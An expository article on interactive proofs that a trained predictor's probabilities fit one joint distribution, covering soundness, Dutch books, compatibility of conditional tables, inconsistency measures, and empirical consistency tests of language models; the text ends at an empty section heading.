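# Interactive proofs that a trained model is consistent with a specification, and what such certificates establish

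## What is an interactive proof about a trained model?

In an interactive proof, one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a precisely stated claim is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power, and the verifier has no reason to trust it. The verifier has little computing power, so it asks the prover questions, chosen partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff first presented the idea in 1985 and defined it in full in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). They developed it to study how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of its claim.

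Interactive proofs fit the way people now buy machine learning. A company trains a model and keeps the hardware and the weights (the numbers set by training), while a client sends questions and gets answers. In *Verification in ML*, their notes on a lecture by Goldwasser at MIT, Kolli and Anand (2026) cast the company as the prover and the client as the verifier. They say the client might want to know that the model is accurate, fair, safe and compliant with regulations, and that it holds up when its inputs shift. The client wants to check this without retraining the model, which would defeat the purpose of handing the work over.

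In August 2026 Paradise, Richardson, Bengio and Goldwasser studied a narrower and more exact property of predictors, which are models that answer questions with probabilities. The property is that all of a predictor's answers fit one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible state of affairs. A predictor can answer far more questions than anyone could ask it, so a client who wants assurance about all the answers needs help from someone who may be lying.

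### Completeness and soundness

Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with high probability. Soundness means that no prover, however powerful, can get the verifier to accept a false claim except with a small, stated probability called the soundness error. *Probabilistic Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2008) uses a simple version of these conditions, in which the verifier always accepts a true claim from the honest prover and rejects a false one at least half the time. Repeating the proof quickly reduces the soundness error below one half.

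Suppose a woman claims that she can taste the difference between two brands of cola. Her host cannot, and doubts her. Out of her sight he tosses a coin, pours brand A for heads and brand B for tails, hands her the glass and asks which it is. He does this 20 times and accepts only if she is right every time. If the two brands taste the same to her, the glass tells her nothing about the coin, and any answer she gives is right with probability 1/2. A bluffer therefore passes with probability 2^-20, or 1 in 1,048,576. A woman who really can tell them apart always passes. (In Goldreich's version the taster is Athena, the drink is nectar from two kinds of jar, and Zeus has a hundred glasses served.)

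By the end, the host believes the two brands differ, though he still cannot taste the difference. He did not need to know how she tells them apart or whether she is honest. Goldwasser and her co-authors write that, in general, the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. This randomness matters because if the host had simply alternated the brands, a bluffer who noticed the pattern would have been certain to pass.

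Real tasters make mistakes, and a more lenient test improves completeness but weakens soundness. A taster who is right 95% of the time gets all 20 glasses right only about 36% of the time, so the strict rule usually rejects a true claim. If the host accepts 18 or more correct answers out of 20, she passes about 92% of the time, but a bluffer's chance rises to 211 in 1,048,576, or roughly 1 in 5,000. With more glasses, the host can improve both figures at once. Repetition also reduces errors in interactive proofs generally. If the honest prover never fails, k independent repetitions cut a soundness error of 1/2 to 2^-k. If the honest prover sometimes fails, the verifier repeats the protocol and accepts when the majority of runs succeed.

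The one in a million is the chance that a given bluffer passes, not the chance that somebody who has passed is a bluffer. If only one claimant in a million can taste the difference, a million claimants yield about one genuine pass and about one lucky one. This is easy to fix by using 40 glasses, which lowers a bluffer's chance of passing to about one in a trillion, but the distinction applies to every certificate of this kind, including certificates about models. Rejection is even weaker evidence because, as Kolli and Anand point out, it means only that the verifier was not convinced. The claim may still be true and the prover inept.

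A soundness theorem also applies only to the exact verifier it describes. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses off-the-shelf language models as prover and verifier in a conversation, and acknowledges that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether such a verifier's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

### What randomness and interaction add to a written proof

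A written proof is a fixed text that anyone can check line by line. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Combine Two ‘Beautiful’ Proof Methods* gives the example of a map that somebody claims can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but checking one only requires looking at each border. It is much less clear how to write a proof that a map has no such colouring. Showing that one attempt fails doesn't rule out the others, and a list of all attempts would be far too long to read.

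Interaction gets around this for some claims of the second sort, and the trick is the cola test again. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one gives the other. To prove that they are isomorphic, the prover just sends the relabelling. To prove that they are not, it would have to rule out every relabelling, and for 20 dots there are about 2.4 × 10^18. Goldreich describes the interactive way out:

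1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs by a coin toss, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover names the graph from which the shuffled copy came.
3. The verifier accepts if the answer matches the coin.

If the two graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell which one was shuffled to make the copy it received. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right in all k rounds is 2^-k. Nobody has found a short written proof that works for all non-isomorphic pairs.

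Interactive proofs can establish more than written proofs only if the verifier uses random coins. If the verifier's questions are predictable, the prover can work them all out in advance, write down its answers and hand over the whole conversation as an ordinary written proof. Goldreich also gives a stronger result, that interactive proofs have this advantage only if the verifier has some chance, which can be tiny, of accepting a false claim.

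Complexity classes describe which claims interactive proofs can prove. They group claims by what it takes to check or settle them as the claims get longer. Below, "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length.

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NP | Claims with a short written proof that a checker without coins can verify in polynomial time | This map has a valid three-colouring |
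| co-NP | Denials of NP claims | This map has no valid three-colouring |
| PSPACE | Claims that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps only after exponential time | The first player can force a win in this game of n moves |
| NEXP | Claims with a written proof that may be exponentially long, so that even reading it is out of reach | A map too large to draw, which a short program describes, has a valid three-colouring |

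IP is the class of claims that have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. The central theorem is IP = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of claims a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast verifier can therefore check any claim in PSPACE by questioning a sufficiently powerful prover, and no claims outside PSPACE have such proofs. Shamir proved the theorem, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The method turns logic into arithmetic, and its core is the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum over exponentially many inputs to a claim about the value of a polynomial at one point. Claims in NEXP need a different arrangement, in which the prover first fixes an enormous written proof and the verifier reads a few places in it at random.

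These classes matter for models because a claim about every input usually has the form of a co-NP claim or something harder. A single bad input refutes the claim that no bad input exists, and anyone can check it. Testing inputs one by one can't feasibly prove the claim, because even a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of plain text, can take some 10^301 values. Interactive proofs can establish such claims, which is the reason to use them in machine learning.

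In *Self-Proving LLMs*, notes on a later lecture in the same MIT course, Gozon and Tian (2026) interpret the theorem broadly. Very informally, they say, any problem one could dream of solving lies in PSPACE, so in principle one can check the answers of a powerful system that one doesn't trust. They also caution that completeness guarantees only that an honest prover exists. It doesn't show how to build one, and the original theorem lets that prover use unlimited computing power. The proofs themselves consist of polynomial coefficients, which no language model learns to write from ordinary text. This last difficulty is smaller when the claim concerns the model as a whole, because the owner can then run a separate program as the prover instead of the model, though the amount of computation the prover needs is still a problem.

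### The model as a circuit

These proof systems prove statements about a mathematical object, which for a trained model is a circuit. When a model runs, a computer multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple function (such as replacing negative numbers with zero) and feeds the results into the next layer. Because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, one can write the entire computation as a network of elementary gates with the weights as constants. One can also do this for a model that picks its answers partly at random, if its random bits count as part of the input.

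Suppose a circuit takes two input bits, a and b, and outputs 1 exactly when a is 1 and b is 0. The formula a(1 − b) gives the right value on all four inputs, and it can also be evaluated at numbers that aren't bits. At a = 3 and b = 5, for example, it gives −12. Such values don't correspond to any input of the circuit, but they are useful to verifiers because two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point of a large enough range. A value at a random point can therefore expose a false claim about a function when its values on ordinary inputs would not reveal the error.

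How much a verifier can learn depends on its access to this circuit. With black-box access, which any customer has, it can send the model ordinary prompts and read the answers. Kolli and Anand aim to obtain guarantees from this access alone. Evaluating the circuit at chosen points is a stronger form of access, because it allows points like (3, 5), which a normal chat window gives no way to supply as circuit inputs. One such evaluation can take about as much computation as one run of the model. The verifier must either do the evaluation itself, which requires the weights, or get the value from someone else and have a reason to believe it.

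A verifier with all the weights can do both of these things and can also study the weights directly. The weights determine the model's answer to every input, but reading them does not show what all those answers are. For a question about all of the same 10^301 inputs, this verifier may therefore need a prover as much as a verifier without the weights does.

### What the claim is about

The claim "this model computed this output" is only about which computation was run. A client who pays for a large model may suspect that the company is answering with a cheaper one, and a proof that the company ran the agreed computation would resolve that doubt. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) describes interactive proofs as a way for an untrusted party to guarantee that it did a requested computation correctly. It distinguishes them from arguments, which give a weaker guarantee because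 convincing "proofs" of false claims may exist, as long as finding one would take an impractical amount of computing power.

A 2008 theorem of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum reduced the work that such proofs require. As stated in Jin's lecture slides (2024), for a circuit with S gates and a longest path of d gates from input to output, the prover's work is polynomial in S. The verifier's work is the input length n times a polynomial in d and the logarithm of S. For a trillion gates that logarithm is about 40, so the verifier does far less work than the prover if the circuit is shallow. The theorem requires that a program with very little memory can describe the circuit's wiring. Trained weights don't follow a rule that such a program could compute, so they would have to be part of the input and would count toward n.

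A proof of this sort does not show that the output is correct, because a model can carry out its computation without error and still give a wrong answer. Correctness is a separate claim, which Gozon and Tian write as an equation between the model's output on one input and the true answer to that input. They contrast it with the average scores that companies publish. An average does not establish whether a particular output is correct, just as a patient cannot learn from a surgical mortality rate of 1 in 100 whether she will survive her own operation. An accurate model may also be unable to prove its answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) reports a small model that almost always found the greatest common divisor of two numbers but could not prove its answers to a simple verifier until it was trained further. The claim that an output is correct makes sense only where someone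 can say exactly what a correct answer is.

A certificate of consistency has to support the claim "this model has this property on all inputs", which is about the circuit as a whole. This claim also needs an exact specification, a condition precise enough that the circuit either meets it or doesn't. Fairness and safety, as people ordinarily use the words, are not yet precise enough to be specifications.

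The words "on all inputs" also rule out a weaker reading that is common in practice, that the model does well on average over some source of inputs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies proofs of this weaker kind, which cover accuracy, harmlessness and many other properties that auditors measure. A model that fails on one input in a billion can easily pass such a test, so passing gives little assurance against an attacker who will send that input.

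A proof about all inputs covers only one fixed circuit. If the company serves its customers from a different circuit, the proof is still valid but gives them no information about the answers they receive. To apply the proven property to a particular answer, a client also needs reason to believe that the certified model computed it.

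## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to be consistent?

A predictor's answers to questions such as "how likely is A if B is true?" are consistent if they all fit one joint distribution. The distribution covers a list of variables, such as whether it rains tomorrow and whether the morning train runs late. A world assigns a value to every variable. A joint distribution P gives each world a nonnegative probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it happens.

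Thimm (2009), in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, writes each answer as an equation. If the predictor gives the number d for A given B, then P matches that answer when

P(A and B) = d × P(B).

The answers are consistent when some P satisfies all these equations. The equations are linear, with one unknown per world, so school algebra is enough to check a few questions. But n yes-or-no variables give 2^n worlds, so for a large model nobody could write the equations down.

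The definition asks only that P exist. The predictor doesn't have to store P or use it to compute its answers.

### Dutch books

Let A be rain tomorrow and B a late train, and suppose a predictor gives these answers:

- P(A) = 0.3
- P(B | A) = 0.8
- P(B | not A) = 0.1
- P(B) = 0.4

Rain with a late train must then have probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and a dry day with a late train 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Together they make P(B) = 0.31, which contradicts the answer of 0.4. The contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. Changing P(B) to 0.31 would remove it, but so would changing P(A) to about 0.43 or P(B | not A) to about 0.23. (Changing P(B | A) alone won't work, because it would have to be 1.1.)

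One way to see why this matters is to imagine that the predictor's owner has to buy and sell bets at the predictor's prices. A $100 ticket on B pays $100 if the train is late, and costs $40. A $100 ticket on B given A costs $80 and works the same way, except that the seller refunds the price if it doesn't rain. A client can now make four trades:

1. Sell the owner a $100 ticket on B, for $40.
2. Buy a $100 ticket on B given A, for $80.
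3. Buy a $100 ticket on B given not A, for $10.
4. Buy a ticket that pays $70 if it rains, for $21.

| World | Trade 1 | Trade 2 | Trade 3 | Trade 4 | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, late | −60 | +20 | 0 | +49 | $9 |
| Rain, on time | +40 | −80 | 0 | +49 | $9 |
| Dry, late | −60 | 0 | +90 | −21 | $9 |
| Dry, on time | +40 | 0 | −10 | −21 | $9 |

The client gains $9 whatever happens. Trades 2, 3 and 4 together are equivalent to buying a ticket on B that always costs $31 after refunds, and the client sells the owner a ticket on B for $40.

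A set of bets that wins in every world is a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a finite set of prices allows a Dutch book exactly when no joint distribution matches all of them. If a joint distribution P matches every price, then each ticket has an average gain of zero under P, and so does any combination of tickets. No combination can then win in every world, because its average gain would be above zero. The converse, that some combination wins in every world when no such P exists, follows from the theory of linear inequalities.

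*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the same idea to score language models. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a $100 ticket on each party for $60, collecting $120 and paying out at most $100. The theorem does not guarantee accuracy, so a predictor can be safe from every Dutch book and still forecast the weather badly.

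### Two tables without zeros

Now drop the answers for P(A) and P(B) and suppose the predictor gives only conditional probabilities, in two tables. One gives p(y|x), the chance of each train outcome y for each kind of weather x. The other gives p(x|y), the chance of each kind of weather for each train outcome. Every entry is above zero. If a joint distribution p(x, y) matches both tables, then

p(x|y) p(y) = p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x),

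and therefore p(x|y) / p(y|x) = p(x) / p(y). The right-hand side is a factor that depends only on x divided by one that depends only on y. So for any x1, x2, y1 and y2, the ratio at (x1, y1) times the ratio at (x2, y2) equals the ratio at (x1, y2) times the ratio at (x2, y1), since both products are p(x1)p(x2) / p(y1)p(y2). Clearing the fractions gives

p(x1|y1) p(y1|x2) p(x2|y2) p(y2|x1) = p(y1|x1) p(x1|y2) p(y2|x2) p(x2|y1).

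This is the four-point condition from Emerson (2026), *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*. It doesn't involve the unknown p(x) and p(y), so anyone can check one instance with eight numbers from the tables. Statisticians know it as the requirement that the two tables have identical odds ratios.

The condition is sufficient as well as necessary, because it lets one rebuild the joint distribution. Choose any starting cell (x0, y0) and call its unknown probability α. Emerson's formula, slightly rearranged, is

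p(x, y) = α × [p(y|x0) / p(y0|x0)] × [p(x|y) / p(x0|y)].

The first bracket moves from the starting cell to (x0, y), using the table that holds x fixed. The second moves from there to (x, y), using the table that holds y fixed. Changing x first and y second gives the same number, because of the four-point condition. For a fixed y, only the factor p(x|y) depends on x, so the rebuilt distribution has the right probabilities of x given y. Writing the formula along the other route shows in the same way that it has the right probabilities of y given x. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines α.

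In the train example, P(late | rain) is still 0.8 and P(late | dry) is still 0.1. If the second table gives P(rain | late) = 0.8 and P(rain | on time) = 0.1, we can find the joint distribution by giving each outcome a weight. We give a dry day with a punctual train a weight of 9. A dry day with a late train then gets 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1, and so does a rainy day with a punctual train. A rainy day with a late train gets 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4, whether we calculate it from the rainy day with a punctual train or the dry day with a late one. The weights add up to 15, so the chance of rain is 5/15, or one third. The two tables determine this probability even though nobody asked the predictor for it, and restoring the old answer of 0.3 would make the whole set inconsistent. If P(rain | late) were 0.6 instead, the first calculation would still give 4 but the second would give 1.5, so no joint distribution would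 exist.

### What goes wrong with zeros

The four-point condition can miss a contradiction when a probability is zero. Emerson gives an example from Arnold and Gokhale (1998) with three values of x and three of y. Each cell below shows p(y|x) followed by p(x|y).

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 2/3 | 0, 0 |
| x2 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3 | 1/2, 2/3 |
| x3 | 1/2, 2/3 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/3 |

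Any two rows and two columns meet in at least one empty cell. Such a cell puts a zero on each side of the four-point condition, which then reads 0 = 0. All nine instances of the condition hold, and yet no joint distribution matches both tables. To see this, give the cell (x1, y1) probability a and go around the six non-empty cells:

1. In row x1 the two entries are equal, so (x1, y2) also has probability a.
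2. In column y2, x2 is half as likely as x1, so (x2, y2) has a/2.
3. In row x2 the entries are equal, so (x2, y3) has a/2.
4. In column y3, x3 is half as likely as x2, so (x3, y3) has a/4.
5. In row x3 the entries are equal, so (x3, y1) has a/4.
6. In column y1, x1 is half as likely as x3, so (x1, y1) has a/8.

But (x1, y1) had probability a, so a = a/8. This means a = 0, which makes every cell zero, so the probabilities can't add up to 1.

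If one of the empty cells were non-empty, this loop of six would split into two loops of four, and the four-point condition would detect the mismatch. In a large table with enough zeros, the shortest loop that reveals a contradiction can be very long. Under the general rule, which Slavkovic and Sullivant (2006) proved in *The space of compatible full conditionals is a unimodular toric variety*, the tables must have their zeros in the same places, and the ratios around every loop of non-empty cells, whatever its length, must multiply to 1. *On compatibility/incompatibility of two discrete probability distributions* (2019) gives a test for tables with zeros that uses the rank of a matrix instead of loops. Emerson proves that long loops also make consistency harder to decide when the tables are given as circuits.

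Zeros also raise a question of definition, because a conditional probability has no value when its condition has probability zero. Emerson distinguishes two versions of compatibility:

- Two tables are weakly compatible if some joint distribution matches them wherever its own conditional probabilities are defined.
- They are strongly compatible if, in addition, every non-zero entry in the tables concerns a condition to which the joint distribution gives positive probability.

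Tables can be weakly compatible even when they contradict each other in many places. In one of Emerson's examples, x and y each take five values. Where both are 1 or 2, the tables violate the four-point condition. At x = 3 and y = 4, one table gives a probability of 1/2 and the other gives zero. Only the four cells where x and y are each 4 or 5 avoid these problems. A joint distribution that puts 1/4 on each of those cells makes the tables weakly compatible, because it gives probability zero to all the conditions that lead to contradictions.

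Thimm's equations have the same loophole, since P(A and B) = d × P(B) holds for any d when P(B) is zero. The betting test has it too. If a predictor gives both 0.9 and 0.2 for B given A, a client who trades on the difference makes money if A happens but only gets refunds if it doesn't, so the profit isn't guaranteed. An unconditional answer such as P(A) = 0.3 closes the loophole, because the joint distribution must then give A a nonzero probability. If a predictor gives only conditional answers, a certificate of weak compatibility could establish almost nothing about it.

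### Measuring inconsistency

Exact consistency is an unrealistic requirement for a working model. A predictor that rounds to three decimals fails it, for example, when it gives three equally likely outcomes a probability of 0.333 each, because the total is 0.999 rather than 1. According to Couteau and colleagues, Paradise and colleagues therefore prove approximate consistency. Defining "approximate" requires a measure of distance.

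Thimm's measure is the smallest total change to the answers that would make them consistent. For the four answers about rain and the train, it is 0.09, which can be achieved by lowering P(B) to 0.31. A second measure is the smallest possible value of the largest single change. Lowering P(B) by 1/30 and raising the other three answers by the same amount also restores consistency, so the distance by this measure is about 0.033. A third measure weights each change by how often people ask the corresponding question.

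| Measure | Distance for the four answers |
|---|---|
| Largest change to any one answer | 0.033 |
| Total change | 0.09 |
| Average change, if people ask all four questions equally often | 0.0225 |
| Average change, if 97% of questions are about P(B) and 1% about each of the others | 0.0013 |
| Richardson and Halpern's measure, explained below | 0.0089 |

A bound on the largest change covers whichever answer a client gets, but it is also the easiest to violate, since one bad answer among a trillion is enough. One bad answer barely affects an average, but an average can be small because nobody asks the questions on which the predictor goes wrong, so a certificate that uses one has to state the distribution of questions. An average can also be lowered by adding questions that the predictor answers correctly. Adding questions can't lower Thimm's total. Thimm claims the same for a version divided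 by the number of answers, but this seems to be a mistake. Adding 96 correct answers about unrelated coin tosses to the four above lowers the average from 0.0225 to 0.0009 without removing the contradiction.

All these measures count differences in plain probability, which can be misleading for rare events. An answer of one in a million where the joint distribution gives one in a thousand is off by about 0.001, as is an answer of 0.501 where it gives 0.5. But if the event is a reactor accident, the first answer understates the risk by a factor of a thousand. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* partly corrects for this with a statistical threshold. It assumes that a good forecaster's estimate of a true probability p contains random noise with variance proportional to p(1 − p). The expected error at p = 0.01 is then about a fifth of the error at 0.5, so a given discrepancy counts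 for more near 0 or 1.

Information measures deal with rare events more directly. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2020) aims to represent conflicting beliefs without first resolving them. Richardson also co-wrote the August 2026 paper. In the 2020 paper's example, a traveller is 95% sure that guns are illegal in some district and thinks there is a 10% chance that the law prohibits "floomps". She then comes to believe, with 92% probability, that "floomp" is another word for gun. Her beliefs about floomps now imply a chance of only 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164 that guns are illegal. She can keep all her beliefs, notice the conflict and look up the law.

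A probabilistic dependency graph stores such beliefs as arrows between variables. Each arrow from X to Y carries a table of probabilities for Y given X, and a weight for how reliable the table is. To score a candidate joint distribution μ against one arrow, Richardson and Halpern use relative entropy, which for each value x is the sum over y of

μ(y|x) × log [μ(y|x) / p(y|x)].

It is zero if μ and the table agree and positive otherwise. The score of μ is the sum, over all arrows, of the arrow's weight times the average of this quantity over x, using the probabilities that μ gives to x. *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022) defines the inconsistency of the graph as the lowest score that any μ can reach. For the train, with equal weights and natural logarithms, the best μ puts P(B) at about 0.354, between 0.31 and 0.4, and its score is 0.0089. *Inference for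 Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) proves that even approximating a graph's inconsistency is intractable in general.

By relative entropy, the answer of one in a million is nearly 3,000 times as bad as the answer of 0.501. If the predictor assigns probability zero to something that has positive probability under μ, the score is infinite. But the score averages over x with weights given by μ, so it has the same weakness as weak compatibility. Contradictory answers about a situation that is nearly impossible under μ add almost nothing to the score. This is a problem if clients consult the predictor about unlikely disasters.

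The right measure can't be settled by a theorem, and the same difficulty comes up elsewhere in model evaluation. Couteau and colleagues discuss statistical parity, which holds when a model approves two groups of people at the same rate. Auditors measure departures from parity as either a difference or a ratio. Approval rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 82% and 81%, but in the first case one group is half as likely to be approved as the other. The appropriate measure depends on what one thinks is unfair about unequal rates, and Couteau and colleagues leave the choice open as a normative question.

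### Formal and informal conditions

Before anyone can prove consistency, someone therefore has to choose the variables, the questions that count, the treatment of conditioning events with probability zero, the distance measure and the tolerance. Once these are fixed, the consistency condition is formal enough for an interactive proof, because whether a circuit meets it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The verifier also doesn't need facts about the outside world, such as whether it rained, because the condition doesn't refer to them.

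The meaning of the variables remains informal, because the equations don't determine whether two names refer to the same thing. A predictor that answers 0.3 to "Will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.8 to "Will tomorrow be wet?" can be consistent if the specification treats these as separate variables, but it contradicts itself if the specification treats them as the same event.

"Harmless" is much further from being formal. Two sensible people can read the same answer about mixing household chemicals and disagree about whether it is harmful, and a proof can't settle their disagreement. A fixed procedure can make the word precise. Couteau and colleagues use a rule that marks each output as harmful or not, and they require the auditor to fix the rule before choosing the test inputs. The rule may rely on human raters, which works for estimating a rate from samples. But nobody can rate 10^301 outputs,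 so for a proof about every input, the rule would itself have to be a circuit, such as a second model trained to recognise harmful text. One could then try to prove that the second model never flags anything the first one writes. Anyone who thinks the second model misses some kinds of harm would have little reason to be reassured by the proof.

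## How much can a user find out without a prover?

A client with black-box access can test a predictor for inconsistency without a prover, by asking it related questions and comparing the answers. One contradiction proves the predictor inconsistent. Researchers have run such tests on language models for several years and keep finding contradictions, although those in the best current models are small.

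### The first tests

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted to evaluate models whose answers nobody can grade, for example because they forecast future events. They put 380 forecasting questions, in a total of 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored violations of four consistency rules from 0 to 1 and called a violation strong if it scored above 0.2.

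| Rule | What consistency requires | Score | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | Gap between P(A) and 1 − P(not A) | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question leaves the answer unchanged | Largest gap between any two versions | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The forecast number of people who have ever climbed Everest doesn't fall in later years | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between forecasts and years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
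| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Square root of the gap between the two sides | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on every rule except Bayes' rule, so Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex rules may keep exposing failures as models improve. Their scoring exaggerates the contrast because it takes the square root of the gap for Bayes' rule. A gap of 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation there, while negation and paraphrase need a gap of 0.2.

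When the researchers asked the identical question four times, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the model did no better on the paraphrase rule or Bayes' rule.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a follow-up by Paleka, Tramèr and other colleagues, tests ten rules, including P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B). It measures all violations on one scale by treating the answers as prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q earns log q − log p if the event happens and log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. Answers of 50% to a question and 60% to its negation score 0.010, which the paper uses as its threshold for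 a violation. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057 because the logarithm penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. By this standard, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, broke the rules in 18% to 66% of cases, depending on the rule and the set of questions.

The more consistent of these forecasters were mostly also more accurate. The paper measures accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Across forecasters, the correlation between the Brier score and violations of the P(A and B) rule was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The corresponding correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation rule, and 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten rules combined.

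According to the paper, part of this correlation arises because stronger models are better at both tasks. In another experiment, a program adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove the profit under a chosen rule. The answers became more consistent under that rule but not reliably under the others, and they became no more accurate. A test with few rules is also easy to pass without knowledge, since a forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules.

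Other studies of models from those years reached similar conclusions. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models systematically broke the rules of probability in ways that resemble human errors. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) concluded that the models it tested could not represent probabilistic beliefs coherently.

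### Finding every contradiction in a set of answers

Testing one rule at a time can miss contradictions that appear only when several rules combine. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead look for the most profitable Dutch book against a whole set of answers. They choose a stake b for each event, positive to buy and negative to sell, with total size at most 1. In any given world the profit is the sum over events of

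b × (payout − p),

where p is the model's answer and the payout is 1 if the event happens in that world and 0 if it doesn't. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the stakes that make the profit in the worst world as large as possible. By de Finetti's theorem it is zero exactly when the answers are consistent, and it equals the distance that the previous section measured by the largest change to any one answer.

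Andrews and Sarkar applied this to 100 stock-days, each one company's shares on one date. They showed the model the last 60 daily returns and divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Four ranges can form 14 events, excluding the empty and the certain event, and they asked about each in a separate session. In one case the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a unit of each narrow event and sells a third of a unit of the wide one gains 0.0111 whatever the market does.

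The most consistent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI has published. Its average guaranteed profit was 0.0021, so restoring consistency would require changing some answers by about 0.2 percentage points. This is small, but too large to be a rounding error, since rounding to four decimals could produce at most 0.00005. The least consistent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average of 0.199. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked in a similar order on consistency and accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.91).

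Inconsistency depended heavily on how the questions were asked. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Adding an irrelevant remark to each single-question prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", usually increased inconsistency, in some cases about tenfold. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. A claim of consistency therefore has to specify the whole prompt, since the same question with a different remark attached is a different input to the circuit.

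Adding questions never lowers the guaranteed profit, because the trader can ignore the new ones. A model whose answers to 14 questions allow no guaranteed profit may still give an inconsistent answer to a fifteenth. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and added questions about both together, the average profit rose by 0.0024. It also rose when they kept the number of questions fixed and chose questions with tighter logical links.

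Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on a harder kind of link. In one item, three newspapers report on whether a factory will close, and the model sees how often each paper's past reports were right. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. One can also get there by way of a hidden fact, whether one of the papers is careful. The records imply that it is careful with probability 0.258. The factory then closes with probability 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, and

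0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate sessions and compared the direct answer with the answer the parts imply. Over 90 items, the two differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models did worse, though nearly all passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of the hidden fact's possible values add up to 1. A client who ran only the simpler checks would have missed most of the inconsistency.

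Rewording the questions separated unstable answers from inconsistent ones. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy. Most of GLM's discrepancies scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of the total, but a large part of Gemini's persisted. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most items and persistently wrong on a few, the pattern a small sample is most likely to miss. In every model, larger discrepancies went with larger errors against the known correct answer, so the test can help to flag unreliable answers even when the correct answer is unknown.

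*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models' answers are rarely exactly coherent but usually need only modest adjustments to reach the nearest coherent set. Better training on text won't necessarily make them coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) considers an ideal next-word predictor whose training text supports a statement more often in one language or format than in another. The predictor might then give the statement 60% in one language and 40% in the other. Both numbers correctly describe the training text, but a user's choice of language is no evidence about whether the statement is true. A trader who buys a bet on the statement at 40 cents and sells it at 60 is certain to make 20 cents.

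### Stated probabilities and decisions

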